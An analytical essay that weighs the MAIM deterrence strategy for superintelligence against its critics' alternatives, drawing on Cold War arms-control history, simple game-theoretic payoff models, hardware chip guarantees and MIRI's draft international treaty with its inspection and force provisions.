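*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of maiming to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely only on spies to decide whether maiming is justified. In the MIRI essay, David Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government must be able to tell when an intelligence recursion is happening before it can threaten to respond to one. If it needs inspectors to tell, it can't use that threat to get them in.

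The problem is not completely circular. Espionage can start the process that inspections are meant to complete, but only if the spies are already quite good. A government can see that its rival has refused inspections, so it could make refusal the trigger for an attack, but it would still have to decide what to attack. Suppose the rival has ten large data centres and one of them is running a recursion. With no further information, a saboteur would have to hit eight to have an 80% chance of stopping it, and at least seven of the eight would be harmless. If spies narrowed the search to three sites, hitting all three would be enough.

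Abecassis suggests that a government without good spies could threaten things that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as ordinary AI projects or infrastructure unrelated to AI. The attacker would not need to know where the recursion was happening, because it would be punishing the refusal to allow inspections.

He thinks this would be unprecedented, and that states have reason to resist such blackmail, since a government that gave in once might expect further demands. Even if it admitted inspectors, their findings would need the utmost scrutiny, because a state acting under duress would have an incentive to show them only some of its facilities. The approach also replaces denial with punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

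The attacker would also have to justify harming people who had nothing to do with superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a proportionate response to a bid for total power. That defence does not obviously cover attacking a country's power station because its government refused to let inspectors into a data centre. Abecassis does not endorse such threats, but he says that they need more research and that governments might have no better option short of war.

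### What produced the agreements of 1972?

The defenders' best-known precedent is the Cold War. The TIME essay describes how the pursuit of nuclear monopoly "eventually gave way to the stability of MAD" (mutual assured destruction) and suggests that AI could follow a similar path.

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz describe how Cold War deterrence led to arms control in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States tried to preserve its nuclear lead. As the lead narrowed, planners considered using nuclear weapons first, so it became important to have forces that could survive such an attack and retaliate. In the 1960s policy shifted to the view that neither superpower could win a nuclear war, yet both kept seeking an advantage through larger weapons, several warheads on one missile and better defences. In their account, this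 competition caused instability that deterrence had not resolved, and the superpowers turned to arms control treaties to address it.

A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) notes that the United States had begun to adopt "flexible response", which gave it options short of all-out nuclear war, even before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Later, it sought to limit strategic arsenals. MAIM's defenders propose a similar order, with an escalation ladder first and limits afterwards. But the superpowers came close to war along the way and signed their first agreements to limit strategic arms ten years after the crisis.

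Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin supplied much of the theory in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control broadly, as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. Their account helps MAIM's defenders in one respect, since it does not require the two sides to be friends. However, they worried especially about weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, because each side may then attack out of fear that the other is about to.

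Deterrence does not explain why the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded when they did. The United States and the Soviet Union could already devastate each other in June 1967, when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin refused, arguing that defence was moral. The two governments planned to start talks in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969.

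By 1972 several other things had changed. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it behind. Each country could count the other's launchers by satellite. Fighting on the Chinese border in 1969 and President Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 gave Soviet leaders a reason to improve relations with Washington. Nixon was using as a bargaining chip a missile defence programme that Congress might not have kept funding. In August 1969 the programme had survived a Senate vote only because the vice-president broke a tie.

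Later historians have given more weight to these other causes. In *The Double Game* (2018), James Cameron emphasises American domestic politics. Nixon disliked accepting vulnerability, but Congress would not pay for the superiority he preferred. John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) argues that Nixon's administration used the talks to slow the Soviet build-up while leaving the United States free to compete in technology, where it was stronger.

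This history supports the defenders' claim that rivals can agree on limits without trusting each other or ending their competition. Deterrence was also probably necessary for the ABM Treaty, because a superpower that thought it could win a nuclear war would have had little reason to limit its defences. But deterrence had existed for years without producing an agreement, and it does not guarantee that an agreement will last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, even though both countries still had forces that could survive a first strike.

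The other causes have no reliable counterparts in AI. The United States and China may not be evenly matched when they need to negotiate, and satellites would help them less. A recursion would also leave them far less time than the 23 years between the first Soviet nuclear test and the ABM Treaty.

### Second strikes and first strikes

Mazarr thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear peace rested on each superpower's secure second strike, not on "the institutionalization" of first strikes. He acknowledges that both superpowers experimented with weapons suited to a first strike and doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, but says senior leaders always recognised that large-scale nuclear attacks were futile.

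The difference matters most when a government is frightened and badly informed. A government whose missiles can survive an attack can wait for better evidence, because it will still be able to retaliate if its fears prove right. Under MAIM, a government that waits may discover that its rival has already built superintelligence, so it has more reason to attack on poor evidence as the rival seems to get closer.

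The same contrast weakens the comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues draw between the ABM Treaty and an understanding not to fortify data centres, although both preserve vulnerability. The treaty helped make a first strike pointless, because it left cities exposed but allowed the superpowers to protect the forces they would use to retaliate. Submarines could hide, silos could be hardened, and each country could defend one field of missiles. An understanding not to fortify data centres would keep exposed the projects that a rival most wanted to destroy, because MAIM depends on first strikes remaining effective.

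Defenders can partly answer this objection, because sabotaging a data centre leaves the victim's nuclear weapons intact. The victim therefore does not face the worst dilemma of a nuclear crisis, in which it must fire its missiles or risk losing them. But those weapons also help the victim deter serious sabotage, and an AI developer that expects an attack has a reason to finish quickly, which can be almost as dangerous.

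Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that MAIM needs to last only some years, and that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for it. They can fairly defend MAIM on its own terms, but if the two systems work so differently, the fact that nuclear deterrence led to treaties is only weak evidence that MAIM will. Neither of the critics' alternatives leads directly to a cap, since Mazarr starts with resilience and promises not to attack, and Frelinger and Mueller do not aim to restrict the pace of AI development.

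### A game with sabotage in it

A simple game can separate the claim that threats help to keep an agreement from the claim that they bring one about. The payoffs here are invented. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race, and the table gives the payoff to one of them:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's payoff is 1 higher if it races than if it holds back, whatever its rival does. An agreement to hold back would therefore be unstable.

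Now suppose a state racing alone expects sabotage, which cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 and racing is now worth only 2, so mutual restraint becomes stable. But if the rival races, holding back is still worth 0 and racing is still worth 1, so mutual racing is stable as well. The threat removes the temptation to break an agreement, but it gives neither state a reason to stop first. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt.

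The next question is how much trust a state would need. Let M be the value of mutual restraint, L the payoff from racing alone, and q the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth Mq on average, and racing is worth Lq + (1 − q). If M is greater than L, a state should hold back when:

q > 1 / (M − L + 1)

| Situation | M | L | The rival must be more likely to hold back than |
|---|---|---|---|
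| No sabotage | 3 | 4 | No chance is high enough |
| Sabotage halves the lone racer's payoff | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| Sabotage always succeeds | 3 | 0 | 25% |
| No sabotage, but the agreement brings larger benefits | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| Both sabotage and larger benefits | 5 | 2 | 25% |

In this game, raising the agreement's value by 2 has the same effect as lowering the value of racing alone by 2. Even if sabotage were perfectly reliable, a state would still need some confidence in its rival. The threat of sabotage does not provide that confidence, but inspections or a history of keeping agreements might.

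Defenders could object that a state would not hold back and accept a payoff of 0, because it would sabotage the racer. Suppose the sabotage works half the time, which is enough to reduce the racer's payoff from 4 to 2 if a racer who is stopped gets nothing. Suppose too that success restores the 3 that mutual restraint would have brought, and that the attempt costs k, including the risk of retaliation. The state that held back would then expect:

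0.5 × 3 − k = 1.5 − k

If k is below 1.5, sabotage is better than accepting defeat, so the threat is credible. But if k is above 0.5, joining the race is better still. Between those two values, both states might believe each other's threats and race anyway. This could change if sabotage did less harm to the state carrying it out or were more likely to succeed. With an 80% chance of success, holding back would be the better choice if k were below 1.4. A threat could therefore bring about restraint without an agreement, but only if carrying it out did the state little harm. That is unlikely for anything more than minor interference, because of the danger of war with a nuclear power.

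### What other models assume

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is already a trust dilemma. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. In their view, these assumptions, which are often used to justify racing, make it self-defeating. A race could provoke a war or end in loss of control, and even a controlled superintelligence could give a few people enough power to end liberal democracy in the country that built it.

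In their illustrative example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The table in their paper matches their argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.) By the formula above, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

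The 11% figure depends on how bad they assume racing to be. They also describe a case in which a government races despite the danger. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, it may prefer to take the first risk. Even if both governments understand the danger, each must also believe that the other will hold back.

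Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of the technology already make restraint stable. They count among those dangers the risk that rivals will attack a project before it succeeds, and they suggest that the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce a treaty. So although their model seems to make sabotage threats unnecessary, it includes some of the fear on which MAIM relies. They do not recommend that governments cultivate that fear.

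Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get the same kind of game when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that deterrence and cooperation would make it safer. Racing alone is worth 3, so restraint is the better choice for a state only if it thinks its rival is more than 33% likely to hold back too. They warn readers to rely on the order of the payoffs and not on the numbers, so the 33% shouldn't be relied on either.

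*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), has a more general model that can produce either kind of game. In the model, two identical countries have the same information. Each chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects risk, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The winner gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of winning. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

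The advantage of accelerating alone, before that cost, is:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than g, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing. The model's payoffs also imply that, in the second case, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival's chance of doing so is above g/c.

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3 (all invented values), then g is 0.2 × 80 = 16. A country would need to think its rival more than 80% likely to hold back if c is 20, but only more than 40% likely if c is 40.

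The model does not include sabotage, but sabotage could be represented as a change in x. If it slowed a lone racer enough to raise the other country's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.4, g would fall to 8. With c at 20, the trust a country needed would then fall from 80% to 40%. Racing would still be the best response to a rival that raced. As in the simpler game, sabotage would make an agreement easier to keep but would not remove the bad outcome.

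Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. One way to sustain an agreement is for each country to threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Ignoring any differences in payoffs before AGI arrives, cheating then benefits a country only if the chance of AGI arriving in the next round, multiplied by g, is greater than c. With g at 16 and c at 10, that chance must exceed 62.5%. The agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems some way off, which is a reason to negotiate early.

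This repeated game counts against the claim that sabotage is the only realistic basis for an agreement, because each country threatens only to resume racing if another cheats, and nobody has to attack a data centre. As Abraham and colleagues point out, the threat would still be useless without a way to detect cheating.

Philip Root's 2026 model for RAND, which ends in mutual sabotage unless shared risks make cooperation possible, does let the countries choose sabotage.

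| Model | Main assumptions | Role of sabotage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Superintelligence brings decisive military advantage; governments are informed and put survival first | A danger of racing | Trust dilemma; imperfect verification may be enough |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Racing is risky, and its winner may not dominate | One way to make restraint safer | Prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma |
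| Abraham and colleagues | Identical countries; one is certain to develop AGI first; shared view of the risks | None | Depends on whether the shared cost exceeds the advantage of racing |
| RAND (Root) | The United States and China compete, at first in a single round | A choice open to both countries | Mutual sabotage, unless shared risks make cooperation possible |

None of these models can show how governments will behave, because their results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. They are more useful for showing which assumptions each argument depends on. In every model, dangers that both countries face help make restraint possible. Sabotage may add to those dangers, but in Root's model it is also the trap the countries have to escape.

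### Expecting threats and building on them

The claim that states will prepare sabotage is much easier to defend than the claim that treaties should depend on it. Military cyber units probably study how to disrupt foreign data centres. But a state can have such plans without announcing a threat, let alone making that threat part of a treaty.

Even the forecast is less certain than the defenders suggest. Abecassis asks why governments, beyond imposing export controls, have not already threatened or carried out sabotage to stop AI progress. Perhaps they have done so in secret, or their leaders are not yet worried enough. In early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that either the United States or China expected to lose suddenly and decisively. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best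 model.

Even if the forecast of sabotage is right, governments still have to decide how to respond. The superpowers faced a similar choice over spying, which both would have done with or without a treaty. The ABM Treaty protected the satellites they used to check compliance, but did not give their human spies the same protection. Negotiators on AI could likewise accept some kinds of monitoring that states already practise while forbidding sabotage. They would then be treating the likelihood of sabotage as a reason to regulate it rather than rely on it for stability.

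Delaney's policy recommendations show that two people who both expect China to consider sabotage could still prepare for it in nearly opposite ways. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want data centres in remote places, with security too weak to keep out the most capable states, and might try to make China more worried about superintelligence. Someone who prefers the race might harden data centres, reassure China that the United States would not crush it, and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage. Delaney recommends research on verification to both, because it would give governments the option of enforcing a pause or a limit whichever strategy they had chosen.

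## What first steps do the critics offer, and do they avoid the threat of force?

Critics of MAIM have proposed several other first steps for governments. None starts with a threat against a rival's AI projects, but most keep the option of using force, either to retaliate for an attack or to stop someone who breaks an agreement. Some would also leave AI development unrestricted, so they could keep the peace for years without producing a treaty that limits AI.

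### Pledges and resilience

Mazarr would start by having the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could adopt this as doctrine without waiting for Beijing. The two governments might then cooperate on dangers that worry them both, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He would also have the United States use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries do not conclude that it means to subjugate them.

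He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. Under the rest of his plan, which does not depend on trust, the United States would gather more intelligence on foreign AI programmes, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society more resilient. Making society more resilient means much stronger computer security, better-protected infrastructure and practice at running essential services when systems fail.

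The plan still includes a threat of force. Mazarr wants any attacker to expect retaliation "across a wide range of tools". A government could make this threat without guessing how close its rival was to superintelligence, because it would be responding to an attack. But retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which matters much less under MAIM. The threat would be useless if covert sabotage ruined an American training run and nobody could identify the attacker.

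Mazarr's main assumption is that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He expects some advantages to take years to matter, because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must make products. If so, no single moment would let one country dominate the rest, and leaders would see this and stay calm.

Developments in 2026 better support the claim that AI progress is uneven than the claim that it is slow. AI produced groundbreaking mathematics, but no country came close to gaining a decisive military advantage from it. But OpenAI's Pachocki says another small improvement in perplexity could bring transformative capabilities. If he is right, smooth progress in training could still produce sudden changes in what AI can do, and a rival would react to those changes.

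Unevenness is also less reassuring if AI is especially good at AI research, since progress there speeds up progress elsewhere. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and automation triples the speed of its research. Six months of work would then produce what used to take 18 months, and a country without the same tools would find it hard to keep pace. Resilience would help that country survive an attack without helping it catch up. Mazarr concedes that leaders might behave differently if a single profound threshold appeared.

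A pledge not to attack could become the first article of a later treaty. The aim of keeping pace is harder to combine with a cap on AI, because a government determined not to fall behind will be reluctant to accept limits until it can check that its rival is obeying them.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller ask for even less trust. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The United States could start immediately and alone. They want the country to avoid disaster however AI develops, and to keep as many options as possible for later. They say explicitly that the strategy is not a plan to win the race or slow it.

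Resilience may win support in Washington more easily than a treaty, partly because it is useful even if nobody attacks. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that if AI accidents are normal, even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, objects that if AI rapidly improved itself, getting through the transition might only postpone defeat. This objection also applies to Mazarr's plan. It is weaker if, as Frelinger and Mueller suspect, the first country to build AGI would not gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

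Countermeasures could also alarm a rival. China might see a system that defeats its AI-enabled weapons as a step towards defeating its nuclear deterrent, much as missile defences worried both superpowers in the 1960s. Frelinger and Mueller could reduce this problem by recommending countermeasures that protect American forces and cities without threatening Chinese missiles, but some countermeasures would do both.

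The Rideout strategy would do little directly to bring about a cap on AI. It might make governments less afraid of losing and so give them more time to negotiate a cap, but it would give them no particular reason to do so.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

A rival might tolerate an American lead if it believed the United States would never use that lead to destroy the rival's independence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. L. C. R. Patell works at GovAI, a research organisation, and O. E. Guest works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

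They identify two reasons for a rival to doubt the promise. First, power changes incentives, so a penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial to a country with superhuman AI and a much larger economy. Second, intentions change, because voters replace governments and overwhelming power might corrupt even a well-meaning one.

Their formal model makes the first difficulty precise. Let D be what an aggressive government would gain by dominating its rival, and m what it would lose by breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if:

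m ≥ D

If a government gains D = 100 by breaking its promise and loses m = 20 from a ruined reputation, it still has reason to break the promise. D may be enormous, and m may shrink as a dominant country stops needing other countries' goodwill. Spending money beforehand to show good faith does not help, because the money is gone whether or not the government later keeps its word. An aggressive government would spend it too, to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable.

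But a rival does not need complete reassurance. In the model, war costs the rival c and being dominated costs it a larger amount, V. If the rival puts the chance of domination at p, attacking is worthwhile when:

p > c / V

Suppose c is 30 and V is 100, so the rival attacks if p is above 30%. (These numbers are invented.) Suppose it sees a 70% chance that AI can bring decisive dominance, an 80% chance that the United States will get there first, and a 70% chance that the United States would then abuse its position:

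0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 39%

The rival attacks, but if American restraint lowered the last figure from 70% to 50%, the total would fall to 28% and the rival would not attack. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much more promising when rivals are unsure of American dominance and hostility than when they are certain of both.

The United States could begin with fairly ordinary measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI models should behave. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons that AI helped design, and a larger say in any first strike. The measures would need careful wording, because one earlier war powers bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, which might exclude a brief attack by automated weapons. Such measures could also backfire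 by suggesting that the United States was about to acquire those weapons.

Patell and Guest's stronger measures are speculative, and they think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today:

- **Escrow:** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields:** Weapons would have built-in limits on offensive use. A missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, for example.
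- **Automatic degradation:** A system that detected an American first strike would lock or destroy important American assets, perhaps by cutting power to military data centres.

Under escrow, as under MAIM, a country deliberately leaves its AI industry exposed. But with escrow, a third party holds the chips and may act only after the United States has attacked someone. Whether an attack has happened is much easier to judge than whether a training run is dangerous. The third party would have to act quickly, though, because a country strong enough to dominate its rival might also be able to take the chips back.

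A promise of restraint also sets a clearer limit than most proposals to cap AI, because "no first strike" differs in kind from "some first strikes", as Schelling's "no gas" did from "some gas". But the promise limits what a government does with AI, not how capable the AI becomes, so it does not address the danger that the builders will lose control of it. MAIM's defenders wrote in AI Frontiers that this danger would worry even a state's allies, who presumably trust its intentions already.

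The strongest form of restraint would be for the United States to build only AI that cannot help dominate other countries, or that reliably refuses to. Rivals would then need evidence that the United States had no secret AI without these safeguards, which might mean tracking large numbers of chips. The United States would therefore need much of the verification that a treaty needs, without getting any promise in return.

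### Guarantees built into chips

Chips might eventually provide some of that evidence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would produce verifiable reports of what the chip had done, and could also block uses the agreed rules did not allow.

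The first step is for rival governments to agree on a design they all trust. They could develop one together, with each side justifying its choices so that nobody can hide a flaw. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Each side would then have to trust its own processor and the mechanism that compares the outputs, but not its rival's processor.

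Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a saboteur slips n altered devices into production and inspectors sample a share s of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Altered devices | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
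| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

This assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered device when they examine it. Sampling would work fairly well against a government that needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but it would do little to stop a government from stealing a powerful model, which Aarne and Petrie note might require compromising only one device. They would add other protections, including tests of every guarantee processor, a registry of chips and searches by national intelligence agencies.

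The hardware is not ready, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might still need "several years" of development. Governments would have to control ordinary AI chips in the meantime. The hardware could enforce a limit on AI without helping governments decide what that limit should be.

Hardware guarantees could make force less necessary, because using chips that block forbidden jobs is a milder way to stop them than a missile strike. But Aarne and Petrie assume that once tampering is detectable, states can deter it through "various forms of retaliation". A trade embargo would avoid military threats, but if the retaliation includes attacks on data centres, governments still have to decide who may order them and on what evidence.

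### A treaty led by the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would settle those questions in advance. David Abecassis, who found several shortcomings in MAIM, is one of the treaty's four drafters. The treaty is the only alternative here that would directly cap AI, and it gives the fullest account of when parties may use force.

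An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would make decisions by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that ran inspections and updated the rules. The drafters give these two countries so much power because no agreement would work without them. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

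The drafters also describe one possible route to the agreement, in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of major training runs.
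3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are being used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on making superintelligence safe, and on related problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world applies what they have learned and builds superintelligence safely.

The first stage already conflicts with MAIM, because a promise to protect power grids would rule out at least some of the cyberattacks on data centres' power supply that MAIM's escalation ladder includes. The early steps require only modest trust, since neither country would have to reveal much. The fourth stage requires far more, because each government must declare its chips and let foreign inspectors near them.

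No step in this sequence requires a government to threaten sabotage first. The sequence does depend on leaders fearing superintelligence enough to want a halt. The drafters accept that this has not happened, and in the version they presented at a 2026 conference, they still wrote that the political will for an agreement did not exist. MAIM's defenders can fairly call this the plan's main weakness. But MAIM also depends on leaders taking superintelligence seriously, since a government that considered it science fiction would have no reason to sabotage anyone.

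### Watching without hiding

Under Article X, parties would promise not to interfere with one another's "national technical means" of verification and not to use deliberate concealment to impede them. The first promise comes from the ABM Treaty, but here it explicitly covers cyber and signals intelligence as well as satellites. If a developer improved its computer security to protect its secrets, that might therefore count as obstructing a treaty partner's spies. The parties would probably have to specify which methods of spying they would tolerate.

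A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. Once the council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. The draft also protects whistleblowers and requires parties to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection.

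The council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for inspections on a member's own territory. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections at home, which weakens the proposal by making inspections partly voluntary for the two countries that matter most. Other members would at least see a refusal, and each country's own intelligence agencies would keep investigating.

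The agreement would make chips easier to disable, as would other proposals to gather them into declared facilities. The drafters see this as an advantage because parties would be less likely to violate the agreement if they expected that others could disable the chips. They call this "deterrence-by-denial", and MAIM relies on the same logic.

### When force would be allowed

Article XII permits "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Parties should use them as a last resort and, except in emergencies, try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The drafters note that similar treaties usually leave such threats unstated. They prefer to be explicit because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and because written conditions may prevent abuse.

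So their treaty does not avoid the threat of force. Many of the acts it permits would look the same as MAIM's from inside the damaged data centre, though the rules around them would differ.

Under MAIM, a government announces its own red lines and may sabotage a project that has broken no promise, whereas the draft allows force only against work that violates limits the parties have already agreed on for training, chips and research. The draft also removes most arguments about motive by treating unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. This test is much clearer than asking whether a project is a bid for dominance. But it would also cover a careless laboratory that went slightly over the limit, so the separate requirement that force be necessary and proportionate would have to protect people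 who had made harmless mistakes.

Under the draft, any party may take a Protective Action without the council's permission, and the council reviews it afterwards. The council works by consensus, so it probably could not condemn an American attack unless the United States agreed. Smaller countries would face a real check, but the two largest powers would decide almost as unilaterally as they do under MAIM. The drafters acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

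The draft requires an attacker to have "credible evidence" of a violation but does not define the phrase. The attacker would have better information than a saboteur has under MAIM, because it could use chip registers, inspections and other parties' reports. However, the draft also allows force against someone who "imminently intends" to commit a violation, so the attacker might still have to do some guessing about intentions. The attacker must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions for stopping, but it does not have to publish its evidence.

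**When force must stop.** MAIM's escalation ladder describes how to increase pressure but sets no agreed point for stopping. Under Article XII, force must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the violator verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The article also forbids annexation and regime change. These conditions restrain the attacker and also support deterrence, because a government has more reason to comply if it knows that compliance will end the attack. However, the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions, perhaps including a certificate that would require it to stop its own attack.

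An accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The drafters hope this is fast enough that others will wait for a ruling. By their figures, 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of the maximum permitted size in less than three hours, so a violation just above the limit could be over before anyone acknowledged the complaint. A run a thousand times larger would take nearly four months on the same chips, leaving much more time for inspection and argument. If the ban on AI research failed, better algorithms would shorten that time.

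The drafters cite Stuxnet, the attacks on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents for Article XII. They rightly caution that precedents show only that such actions are possible, not that they work. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors, who left just before the bombing and did not return for nearly four years. Inspections in Iran also broke down after the attacks there. Enforcement that ended inspections would badly damage a treaty that relies on them.

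### Nuclear powers and countries that never signed

If China exceeded the limits and refused to stop, the draft would give the United States a much better justification for sabotage than MAIM does. China would have broken a promise, and other parties would probably support some response. The written limit would also be a focal point, which would make the threat more believable.

But China would still have nuclear weapons, so an American president deciding whether to bomb a Chinese data centre would face nearly the same risk of war as under MAIM. To reduce this risk, Article XII has parties promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocations and not to retaliate. That promise would be most useful after a small cyber operation against a government that wanted to stay in the treaty, and least useful against one that had already decided to break it.

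The drafters want force available against leaders who wrongly think that recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them, since leaders who believed it would probably kill everyone would need little deterring. But the leaders who expect to benefit would also be the most likely to see an attack as an attempt to keep them weak, and to respond accordingly.

A country could also withdraw, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove or disable its large chip clusters and other equipment that could help it build superintelligence. The drafters know of no earlier treaty that demands so much from a departing member. They point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A nuclear-armed country that wanted to leave with its chips might refuse to comply, and the other parties would then have to decide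 whether to attack it.

The critics suggest ways to make withdrawal harder without missiles. The United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or countries could keep important AI facilities on the territory of third parties. These measures would make the threat more likely to work against a nuclear power, since shutting down chips is less likely to start a war than bombing the building that houses them. But they would also let one government cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated dispute, so each would want strong protection against misuse before accepting them.

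The draft treaty is weakest against the charge of legitimising preventive attack when the target is a country that never signed. Parties could deny that country AI chips and, if it seemed to be building superintelligence, attack it. Treaties do not normally bind countries that reject them, so from its point of view it would be threatened under a rule it had never agreed to. It would have no vote on the limits and no right to use the treaty's complaints procedure if an attack was unjustified. The drafters answer that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. This is a serious argument if they are right about the danger, but it is much the same as the argument for MAIM.

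Parties would probably be more willing to use force against weak outsiders than against each other, as governments have been with nuclear programmes. That might still prevent some dangerous projects, but it would also make the treaty look like a way for two AI powers to police everyone else, which could discourage other countries from joining. The drafters propose to offer members security and access to AI for permitted uses, which seems a better way to recruit countries than Article XII.

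The draft goes furthest towards answering the objection that there is no obvious point at which to set limits, because its parties would write the limits down and revise them together. It also gives countries less reason for concealment, provided they expect to be safe when they declare their chips and obey the rules. It would still permit preventive attacks, but in fewer circumstances.

| Proposal | Does it legitimise preventive attack? | Does it reward concealment? | Does it give limits somewhere to settle? | What force remains? |
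|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Yes, before any agreed rule exists | Yes, especially if declared sites remain targets | Only roughly, at an intelligence recursion | Preventive sabotage, from covert interference to missile strikes |
| Pledges and resilience (Mazarr) | No, governments would renounce it | Partly: pledges reduce the motive, but the plan includes hiding some AI assets | No, it does not limit AI | Retaliation for an attack |
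| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | No | Less than MAIM, if resilience does not depend on secret sites | No, it deliberately leaves the pace of AI alone | Means to counter AI-enabled aggression |
| Demonstrated restraint (Patell and Guest) | No, it aims to make such attacks less tempting | Less than MAIM, if rivals believe the promise | For the use of AI, but not for its development | Ordinary defence, and perhaps automatic penalties for a first strike |
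| Hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie) | Not in itself, though it depends on how states punish tampering | Less for new chips, but states could still hide old ones | It can enforce a limit once governments have chosen one | Unspecified retaliation for tampering |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, but mainly against violations of written rules; the licence extends to countries that never signed | Less than MAIM, if obeying the rules keeps declared sites safe | Yes, though the parties must keep revising the numbers | Sabotage and military action as a last resort |
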